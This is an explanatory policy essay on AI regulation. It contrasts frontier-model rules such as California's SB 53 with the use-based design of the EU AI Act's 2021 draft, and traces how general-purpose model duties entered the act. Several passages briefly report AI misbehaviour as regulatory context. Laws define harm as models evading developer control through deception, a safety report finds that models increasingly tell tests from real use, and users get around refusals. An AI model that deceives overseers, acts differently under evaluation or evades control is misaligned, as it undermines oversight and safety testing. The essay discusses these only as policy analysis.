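# AI regulation built without a frontier-model framing: the early EU AI Act, China, Japan and Singapore

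## What a frontier-model framing is, and how other countries can test it

AI regulation, which here includes executive orders and official guidance as well as laws, has a frontier-model framing when its main objects are the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that develop them. "Frontier" means the leading edge of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. This framing has become prominent since 2023, first in the United Kingdom and the United States. Regulators can instead attach duties to a use, such as ranking job applicants by software, to an industry, such as banking, or to any service that reaches the general public.

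The European Commission in 2021, and the governments of China, Japan and Singapore in the same period, wrote AI rules without a frontier-model framing. All four took up frontier risk later. Their experience is useful evidence on whether AI regulators tend to arrive at that framing independently or whether it spread from particular people, companies and events.

### The parts of the framing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) is the clearest legal example of a frontier-model framing. Brookings calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law has a trigger, a regulated party, a class of harms and a point at which the duties begin. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

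California's SB 53 applies to a model with broad training data and general abilities if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. That total includes the first training run and any fine-tuning or other later training by the developer. This kind of legal trigger is called a compute threshold. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication.

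Developers plan these operations in advance, so they know before training starts whether the law will apply to them. The count is a fairly good proxy for capability, though it does not measure danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, points out that models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. But a fixed threshold catches more and more models unless someone raises it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 operations (the figure the EU later chose), and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than thirty by June 2025. Better training methods also let models below the threshold do what only models above it could do before. California addresses this with a yearly review of the definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. Legislators can also base the trigger on tests of what a model can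 do. That comes closer to the underlying concern, but it requires an agreed test and a model to run it on.

The regulated party is the developer. SB 53 puts basic duties on anyone who trains or starts training a frontier model, and heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that only uses the model has no duties under the act.

The harms are few and very large. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user (loss of control). The definition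 doesn't cover a biased hiring tool, no matter how many applicants it wrongly rejects.

The law can apply to a model before it has any customers. Developers must publish a report on a new model before or when they release it. Large developers must also explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

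### The argument of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest early case for such rules. Its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, though the paper notes that each author did not necessarily endorse every claim. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because most of the duties it proposes begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

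Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer may release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous capability. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, can appear quite suddenly. Users then find more after release. Asking a model to reason step by step raised performance on some tasks, and so did connecting it to a calculator or a search engine. Critics had already argued that the sudden jumps are partly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which makes gradual progress look abrupt. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict the jump.

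Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Whether a use is harmful also often depends entirely on context that the developer cannot see. For example, the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The third step is that models spread. A model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people can misuse it than could have built it. Its developer may publish it, and others may reproduce or steal it. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the model's parameters on public websites within a week.

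Anderljung and colleagues conclude from these three problems that rules for particular sectors will leave some of the worst risks uncovered. A financial or medical regulator watches known firms in its field, but the person who misuses a frontier model may be a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises. They therefore want government to act earlier, on the developer, through safety standards, reporting that lets regulators see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They give 10^26 operations as an example of a trigger. That was probably more than any developer had used by then, and they estimated that the computing would cost close to $100 million or more.

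Parts of this have held up well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On the spread of models, an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts openly downloadable models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability.

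The argument from these problems to a particular form of law is weaker, because it assumes that dangerous models will keep needing resources that only a few companies have. The authors concede that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. Their definition also excludes narrow systems, which they would leave to more targeted rules. These include the kind of drug-discovery model that, in one experiment they cite, generated over 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers directed it to. They present frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy, alongside rules for the harms of existing AI, so a government with use-based or sectoral rules could accept their case for adding frontier rules without giving up the ones it has.

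### From Bletchley to California, and what still stands

The idea entered government documents within four months. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. It required companies to tell the federal government about their plans to train "dual-use foundation models", their protection of the finished models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on a better definition, the reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition gives three examples of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and escape from human control. All three closely match examples in the July paper, which also had a fourth that the order omits, mass-produced persuasive disinformation. Both documents describe the evasion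 of human control "through means of deception", followed by "and obfuscation" in the paper and "or obfuscation" in the order. The similar wording suggests that the order's drafters consulted the paper or something from the same circle.

Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park for an AI safety summit hosted by the British government. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier and that developers of frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. It created no legal duties and left countries free to classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws.

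SB 53 followed on 29 September 2025. The legislature's findings cite expert advice to the state's governor from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, two of the 2023 authors, had reviewed a draft of the report. The act's trigger, a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", repeats the federal order word for word.

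President Donald Trump had rescinded the order by then, on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Bletchley Declaration remains as a political text, although later summits turned towards investment, national self-reliance and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 is in force, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that could threaten SB 53 by overriding state AI laws for three years.

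### One model under four triggers

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it. A recruitment agency uses the model to rank applicants, a bank uses it to help decide on loans, and a start-up offers the public a chatbot that runs on it. In simplified form, the four kinds of trigger apply to these companies as follows.

| Trigger | Companies it selects | Companies it passes over |
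|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (compute or capability) | The developer | The agency, the bank and the start-up |
| Use, where hiring and credit are listed uses | The agency and the bank, and whoever supplied their tools for those purposes | The start-up; the developer, if it supplies only the general model |
| Sector, through a financial regulator | The bank | The other three, unless another regulator covers them |
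| Public reach or content | The start-up, and the developer if it runs a public chatbot of its own | The agency and the bank, whose tools stay in-house |

The Commission's 2021 draft worked mainly by use, Japan and Singapore mainly by sector, and China by public reach and content.

If the model had needed a thousandth of the computation, the frontier rule would no longer apply to anyone, while the other three would still apply to the same companies. This shows the framing's limit, because an unfair loan decision does the same damage whether the model behind it is large or small. If the developer instead kept the original large model only for its own research, the agency, the bank and the start-up would no longer be involved, and only the frontier rule would apply. This is the best argument for the framing, since the other rules apply only once somebody puts the model to a particular use or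 offers it to the public.

### What each hypothesis predicts

One hypothesis is that the frontier framing is natural. As models grow more capable, any competent government will notice that a few developers create risks its existing rules miss, and will make those developers answerable. If so, governments should arrive at the framing independently, prompted by an incident at home, tests by their own agencies, or the rise of a powerful domestic developer. The timing should follow advances in capabilities, and the legal details should differ between countries because officials working separately seldom choose the same numerical thresholds.

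The rival hypothesis is that governments imported the framing from a particular set of authors, companies and summits, and might never have produced it alone. If so, they should adopt it after foreign publications and meetings, and copy its thresholds unchanged, perhaps even where no domestic company comes near them. Their advisers should include developers and researchers close to those developers, and their interest should fade when the exporting country loses interest. Political scientists call such borrowing policy diffusion, and they use the term cognitive capture when regulators absorb an industry's way of seeing a problem. Anderljung and colleagues warn that, under their proposal, regulators who depend on private expertise may drift towards pro-industry positions. They also hoped that "bold leadership" by the United States or Britain would inspire similar efforts elsewhere.

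A third possibility is that the need is general but the legal form is borrowed. A government might have good reasons of its own to worry about the strongest models and still copy another country's definitions, because drafting is hard and a text already exists.

None of the three settles whether the framing is wise. Governments can reach a bad idea independently, and they can import a good one.

The evidence can be mixed even within one country, as the United States shows. In June 2026 the administration that had scrapped Biden's order issued its own, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber capability, and invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise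 licensing. Defense One (2026) links the change of approach to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a marked ability to find security holes in software. So a government that had rejected the earlier policy made frontier models an object of policy again, with its own reason and trigger. That favours the first hypothesis, or at least the general need.

Evidence for the second appeared the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer published a blueprint for federal law that would write the California, New York and Illinois acts into national legislation and then bar the states from going further. Advocacy groups are also a channel. A California Legislature analysis lists three of them as the official sponsors of SB 53.

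Convergence alone therefore proves little, since all three hypotheses allow for it. Telling them apart requires evidence of who proposed the rule, what reasons officials gave, and where the words and numbers came from. Even then, the four cases are not independent. China, Japan, Singapore and the EU all took part in the Bletchley summit, and all but China also joined a meeting there with leading developers on testing the next generation of models (UK Government, 2023). Experts nominated by all four advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier. After November 2023 none of these governments could have arrived at the idea independently, so the later record can show only whether they had their own reasons for adopting it and how much of the regulatory machinery they copied. The Commission's draft of April 2021 avoids this problem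 because the Commission finished it more than two years before the summit.

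## The European Commission's 2021 draft: regulating uses, not models

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft AI Act, which the European Parliament and the national governments would then amend and adopt. The stated aim of the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), was to address "risks of specific uses of AI", which the Commission sorted into four levels. The draft had no category for general-purpose models and no threshold of computing power or capability. Its definition of an AI system covered both large language models and simple statistical scoring programs, and a supplier's obligations depended on what the software was for.

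### The four levels

At the top level, the Commission put four practices that it wanted to ban. Two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm: subliminal techniques, and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable through age or disability. A Commission official illustrated the first with an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe. The third was scoring people's trustworthiness, by or for public authorities, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or counts against someone in an unrelated context. The fourth was live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, by police in public places. Only this ban had exceptions, which included searching for missing children and preventing an imminent attack.

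High-risk systems, the second level, could go on sale if their suppliers met a list of requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already required an outside body to check before sale, as it does for many medical devices. A system was also high-risk if it served one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within those areas but could not add a new area on its own.

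Suppliers of high-risk systems had to manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The systems also had to be appropriately accurate and secure. A company that broke the data rules or one of the bans could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

The third level carried only duties to inform. People had to know when they were dealing with a chatbot, or when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Users of systems that made "deep fakes" had to disclose that the content was artificial, but this rule covered only images, audio and video, so an organisation could publish a machine-written article without a label.

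For everything else the Commission offered voluntary codes of conduct. It also meant to stop national governments from adding their own rules, since the draft's main legal basis was the EU's power to build a single market. The European Parliament's summary lists preventing market fragmentation among the proposal's objectives. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) concluded in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the draft fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems, including those on which it placed no duties. A member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, for example, would have needed a narrow treaty exception and the Commission's approval. A national law on large models would presumably have needed the same.

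### Why the purpose of a product matters in EU law

The draft classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider is any company, public body or individual that "develops an AI system", or pays someone else to build one, in order to market it or put it into service under its own name.

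That legislation goes back to 1985 and covers products such as toys, lifts and protective equipment. The law states safety requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, then write detailed technical standards at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows one of these harmonised standards, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements. The manufacturer checks the product (the conformity assessment), in some cases with an independent certifier, and attaches the CE mark, which allows the product to circulate throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities can inspect products afterwards and withdraw dangerous ones. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority assesses each product before it goes on sale.

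This method works only if a product's purpose is known, because otherwise nobody can specify the hazards or the tests. Trampolines and children's chemistry sets are both toys, but they have separate European standards. A manufacturer can test a trampoline for falls and a chemistry set for burns, but can't test a toy in general for everything a child might do with it. EU law also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, which slightly widens the range of hazards they must examine.

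The Commission applied this logic to software. Under the draft, a high-risk system's data had to be good enough for its intended purpose, and its remaining risks had to be acceptable when people used it for that purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way. Tests also had to suit the purpose, but the draft specified that they "do not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". By contrast, advocates of frontier regulation in 2023 proposed that developers search a model for dangerous abilities that no one intended it to have.

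The content of the requirements came from a different source, the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018. The headings in the group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 became the duties for high-risk systems, after more than 350 organisations had tried out a checklist version. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 set out options for dealing with the risks of "certain uses" of AI and drew 1,215 responses in a public consultation. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, while the consultation was still open.

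Officials then compared several designs, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk. They chose duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. None of the options classified systems by capability or developers by size.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that two-thirds of the expert group's members represented industry. Some members said that pressure from companies led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. Companies were thus already shaping European AI policy when it dealt with uses, so their presence in the later debate about frontier models does not by itself show that they caused the new framing.

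### GPT-3 under the draft

When the Commission published its proposal, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let customers' software send the model text and receive a continuation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Training it took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, far below the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 in later laws. The example therefore shows how the draft dealt with generality, but reveals little about how it would have dealt with extreme capability.

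Here are three situations involving GPT-3. In the first, OpenAI offers the interface to any business that wants it. In the second, a recruitment agency instructs GPT-3 to score CVs against a job description and sells the resulting screener to employers under its own name. In the third, an employer's staff paste CVs into the interface and ask which applicants to interview, although neither OpenAI nor anyone else has described GPT-3 as a recruitment tool.

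| Duty in the draft | General interface | Agency's CV screener | CVs pasted into the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check data, write documentation, self-assess and register | Nobody | The agency | Nobody, on a literal reading |
| Follow the instructions and monitor the system | Nobody | The employers | Nobody |
| Tell people that they are dealing with a machine | Possibly OpenAI | The agency, if applicants converse with the tool | Nobody, since the staff already know |

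OpenAI was a provider in the first situation. It was based in the United States, but the draft covered foreign companies that sold in the EU. However, completing text was not an Annex III use, and it did not fit in any of the eight areas, so the Commission could not have added it later without new legislation. The bans hardly applied either. They covered both the sale and the use of manipulative systems, but only if the vendor intended the systems to manipulate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a vendor could avoid the bans by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it.

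The duty to disclose chatbots was harder to assign. It fell on the provider of a system intended to interact with people, but customers could use GPT-3 to write social media posts as easily as to run a chat service. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether OpenAI would have to add "#bot" to every output or train the model to disclose that it was a bot. They thought the first option was far from technology-neutral and the second was technically daunting for a system that could equally well produce fake legislation or a fake news article.

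The agency in the second situation was clearly a provider, because it had developed a system for a listed use and was selling it. It could carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certifier, and then had to attach the CE mark and enter the screener in a public EU database. If it later found a serious risk, it had to inform the authorities. The employers who bought the screener were "users", the draft's word for organisations that operate a system (the usual term is now "deployers"). They had to follow the agency's instructions and watch for malfunctions. If the agency had kept the screener for its own recruiting, it would have had both sets of duties.

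OpenAI had no enforceable duty to help. A recital, which explains a law without binding anyone, called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with companies in the agency's position. Yet the agency's technical file had to cover the role of pre-trained models, the training methods and the computational resources used. The 2021 draft treated the amount of computing as an entry in a file about a finished product, whereas California would later use it to decide which models to regulate. The draft made some allowance for providers that had not trained a model themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that customers of general-purpose services could face assessments they lacked the expertise to carry out.

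The draft act probably would not have covered the third situation, although data protection and discrimination law would still have applied. The employer is making the same kind of decision as the agency's customers, with the same model and possibly worse instructions. But high-risk status depended on the purpose the provider had declared, and OpenAI had declared nothing about recruitment. The draft did turn a user into a provider if the user changed the purpose of a high-risk system, but GPT-3 as OpenAI sold it was not high-risk. A regulator might have argued that the employer had created its own system and put it into service. It is doubtful, though, that typing a request counts as developing an AI system, and the argument gets weaker the easier the model is to use.

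### Two kinds of criticism

Most of the early legal criticism concerned the rights of people affected by AI systems and whether anyone would enforce the rules, not general-purpose models. A job applicant unfairly rejected by the CV screener would have had no right under the draft to file a formal complaint or sue. The EU's data protection authorities called the absence of affected individuals from the text a "blind spot". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought enforcement would be even weaker than under EU data protection law, where complaints from individuals had at least forced some important cases into court. The Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 extra full-time staff, an estimate the two called dangerously optimistic.

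They also objected to the product-safety procedures. Standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules, and companies would then assess their own compliance. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only those for remote biometric identification needed a check by an outside certifier, and only until the standards were ready. Some of the bans were so narrow that they might never apply. The ban on manipulation, for instance, covered only practices likely to harm an individual, although harm from manipulative design often builds up gradually without a single serious event. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, recount similar demands from civil society groups for more attention to fundamental rights.

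Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius spend only a few of their 110 paragraphs on their complaint about general-purpose models. They object that the draft assumed one company builds a system for a purpose and another uses it, while services such as GPT-3 let the customer do part of the building. They suggest dropping the sharp line between provider and user and recognising hybrids. They do not ask for special duties on the most capable models, and their examples are fake news articles and misplaced paperwork, with no mention of weapons or loss of control. Gstrein and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally, saying that a system without a specific purpose is hard to fit into categories that depend on purpose.

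These criticisms call for different laws. A right to complain would help the rejected applicant whether the screener ran on GPT-3 or a simple formula, and safety tests on GPT-3 would not provide that right. Better enforcement of the high-risk rules would not have placed any duty on OpenAI in the first situation.

The second complaint shows that European lawyers had identified a gap around general-purpose models by July 2021, two years before the main paper on frontier regulation and the Bletchley summit. This supports the view that governments could have found their own reason to regulate such models, but not the idea that they would naturally have focused on frontier models. The problem these lawyers saw came from how companies reuse a model, however powerful it is. One article is also weak evidence of what legislators noticed. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT,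 which OpenAI launched in November 2022, surprised legislators, and the separate rules for models came only after a further campaign.

### The case for regulating uses

The Commission had good reasons to regulate uses rather than models. One of the draft's opening recitals links the risks of AI to the circumstances of "its specific application and use", and much of the evidence supports this. Gstrein and colleagues cite a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre and markedly worse in similar scans from another. The developer could have missed this when testing the model. The second centre was better placed to discover it, because it had the scanners and the patients and knew whether a doctor would check the result.

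Social harms also depend on how a system is used. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission had to consider whether people could opt out of a system, how much power its operator had over them, and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. A developer cannot determine any of this by examining the model alone. The Commission also limited the list to systems whose risks had already appeared or were "likely to materialise in the near future". Legislators could therefore cite actual injuries and unfair decisions, while advocates of frontier rules have to rely more on what a model could do.

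But the draft applied this reasoning only in part. If the organisation that operates a system knows the context best, it should carry substantial duties, yet the Commission put nearly all of them on providers. An earlier version, leaked before publication, would have required employers and other users to let their staff overrule a system without fear of consequences. The published draft left users largely free to decide how to organise human oversight.

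This division works tolerably well when the provider is close to the use, as a maker of medical software usually is. It fails for the CV screener because the agency, which knows recruitment, cannot retrain GPT-3, while OpenAI, which can, doesn't know about the agency's applicants. If the model tends to mark down CVs from one ethnic group, every company that builds a screener on it has to discover the fault separately, and none can correct it at the source. This is a sound argument for placing some duties on the developers of widely reused models, even fairly weak models.

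Deliberate misuse is a stronger reason to consider capability. A fraudster who uses GPT-3 to write phishing emails does not declare a purpose, and no other company in the supply chain has one to declare. The draft required providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if a system was already high-risk, so OpenAI would have had no duty to consider the fraudster.

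## How general-purpose models were added to the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act that entered into force in August 2024 puts duties on OpenAI, Google and other developers for the models they supply, regardless of how customers use them. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include these duties. The Council and the European Parliament, which amend and adopt EU laws, added them. In the Council, ministers of the member states vote, and a different government takes over as chair every six months. The government in the chair, known as the "presidency", drafts the Council's compromise texts. Once the Council and Parliament had each settled their positions, they negotiated a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

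In 2022 the Council decided that suppliers of general-purpose AI should have duties of their own. Stricter duties for the most capable models, the defining feature of a frontier-model framing, entered the talks only in autumn 2023. The table compares how each successive text would treat GPT-3 and a hypothetical model trained with 100 times as much computation.

| Text | Supplier's duties for GPT-3 | Extra duties for the larger model |
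|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | None, except possibly chatbot disclosure | None |
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | None | None |
| French text, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, unless the supplier is small or rules out high-risk uses | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission has specified them | None |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Risk assessment, safeguards against illegal output, summary of copyrighted training data | None |
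| Final act, 2024 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

### The Council's reversal, 2021 to 2022

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for warning about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, told the Commission that the draft did not deal with general-purpose models. Other respondents to the public consultation made the same point, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Risto Uuk is describing events he took part in, as he heads the institute's European policy work and helped shape the provisions in question. The date is plausible, though, because Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had published a similar complaint the month before.

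The Council at first took the opposite approach. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed a new Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, which explained that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Whoever later gave the system a purpose would become its provider, rather than the original supplier.

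The presidency's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), pointed out that the supplier of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied. But the exemption left the recruitment agency in the GPT-3 example responsible for a model it could not change. Several governments already wanted to reconsider how the draft divided responsibilities along the supply chain. Uuk calls the Slovenian text, which addressed general-purpose AI separately only to exempt it, the earliest hint that the Commission's design had a gap.

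France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption in May. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and covered any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. Because these systems lacked an intended purpose, their suppliers were to replace that term, wherever it appeared in the high-risk rules, with the system's "possible use" for something high-risk.

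OpenAI would have had to manage GPT-3's risks, check its training data, document the model, and make it suitably accurate and secure. It would also have had to assess its own compliance, monitor the system after sale, and give companies such as the recruitment agency the information they needed to comply themselves. The French text left out the requirements for logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product.

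Small and medium-sized suppliers were exempt altogether. Any other supplier was exempt if it ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. If it then detected a significant trend of misuse, it had to act. OpenAI might therefore have avoided most of the burden, at least while customers complied, by adding a sentence to its terms of service that forbade recruitment and the other listed uses.

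A model's power did not affect whether it counted as general-purpose. The definition covered translation and image recognition, so a modest translation program could qualify alongside GPT-3. The French presidency's stated aim was to share responsibilities fairly along the supply chain, which concerns commercial relations and has little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

The Czech presidency weakened this in the second half of 2022. A September draft by the Council of the EU (2022) began to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems. In the Council's final version, the requirements no longer applied directly. Instead, the Commission would have 18 months from the act's entry into force to consult, study the likely effects and specify how the high-risk rules should apply. National governments kept the final say over that step. Their ambassadors agreed this text unanimously on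 18 November 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve days later, and ministers approved the text on 6 December.

Developers had been lobbying against the French approach. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, a month after the French text. They were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo (2023) obtained through a freedom of information request for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied AI to high-risk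 uses. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of the act's risk-based approach, and asked for a full impact assessment.

*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, attributes the decision to postpone the question to this pressure and a late push by the US government. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence that the companies caused the delay, because governments that had never regulated such systems also had their own reasons to study the effects first.

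### Parliament's rules for foundation models, 2023

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Members of the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and now had a product that their voters knew. In March, the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. This would have added a technology to the Commission's list of high-risk uses. Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat, objected that many of the activities it would cover "are not risky at all".

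Parliament instead created a separate category, the foundation model, a term it took from a Stanford University paper. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* defines it as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Under a new Article 28b, suppliers had to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If the model generated text, images, audio or video, they also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

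MEPs justified the new category by the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*. Gstrein and colleagues cite a parliamentary adviser, Kai Zenner, on the hope of catching faults such as biased language early in development, whatever the final product. The recitals in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) add that small companies buying AI components may have to accept whatever contract a large supplier offers, so Parliament wanted unfair terms not to bind them. These concerns are about dependence on a supplier and apply whether or not the model is near the frontier.

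In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, also called for wide coverage in a statement with dozens of other signatories. They urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI during development and not to let suppliers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, as the Council's text did. AI Now wanted similar coverage to the Future of Life Institute, but for rather different reasons. Its main concerns were existing harms and concentrated corporate power.

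Companies had far more access to legislators than civil society groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, when members were proposing the new duties. That month Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should concentrate on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

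OpenAI got part of what it wanted when Parliament's final position left out an earlier amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for a human's. OpenAI had recommended scrapping the amendment. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the separate category for foundation models. High-risk status carried many more duties, which helps explain that support. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful systems. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

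### The top tier and the revolt of November 2023

By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were considering an extra tier for "very capable foundation models". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a description of them as models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood". The proposed duties included regular outside testing and independent audits. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier. No earlier text had based a supplier's duties on how powerful its model was.

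Google and Microsoft took opposite sides on the new tier. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft argued that the act should cover only "the most capable category of models". Google called on the negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is produced instead of crash-testing the finished vehicle. In September, however, Google had wanted duties only for the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Both companies had sought to narrow Parliament's rules, which applied to every foundation model, by limiting duties to the most capable ones. Microsoft was likely to face the top-tier duties, so its position cannot have been purely an attempt to escape regulation.

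The most serious opposition came from European governments. France had hopes for Mistral AI, which former Google and Meta researchers founded in May 2023 and which raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped organise a letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, which raised $500 million that autumn.

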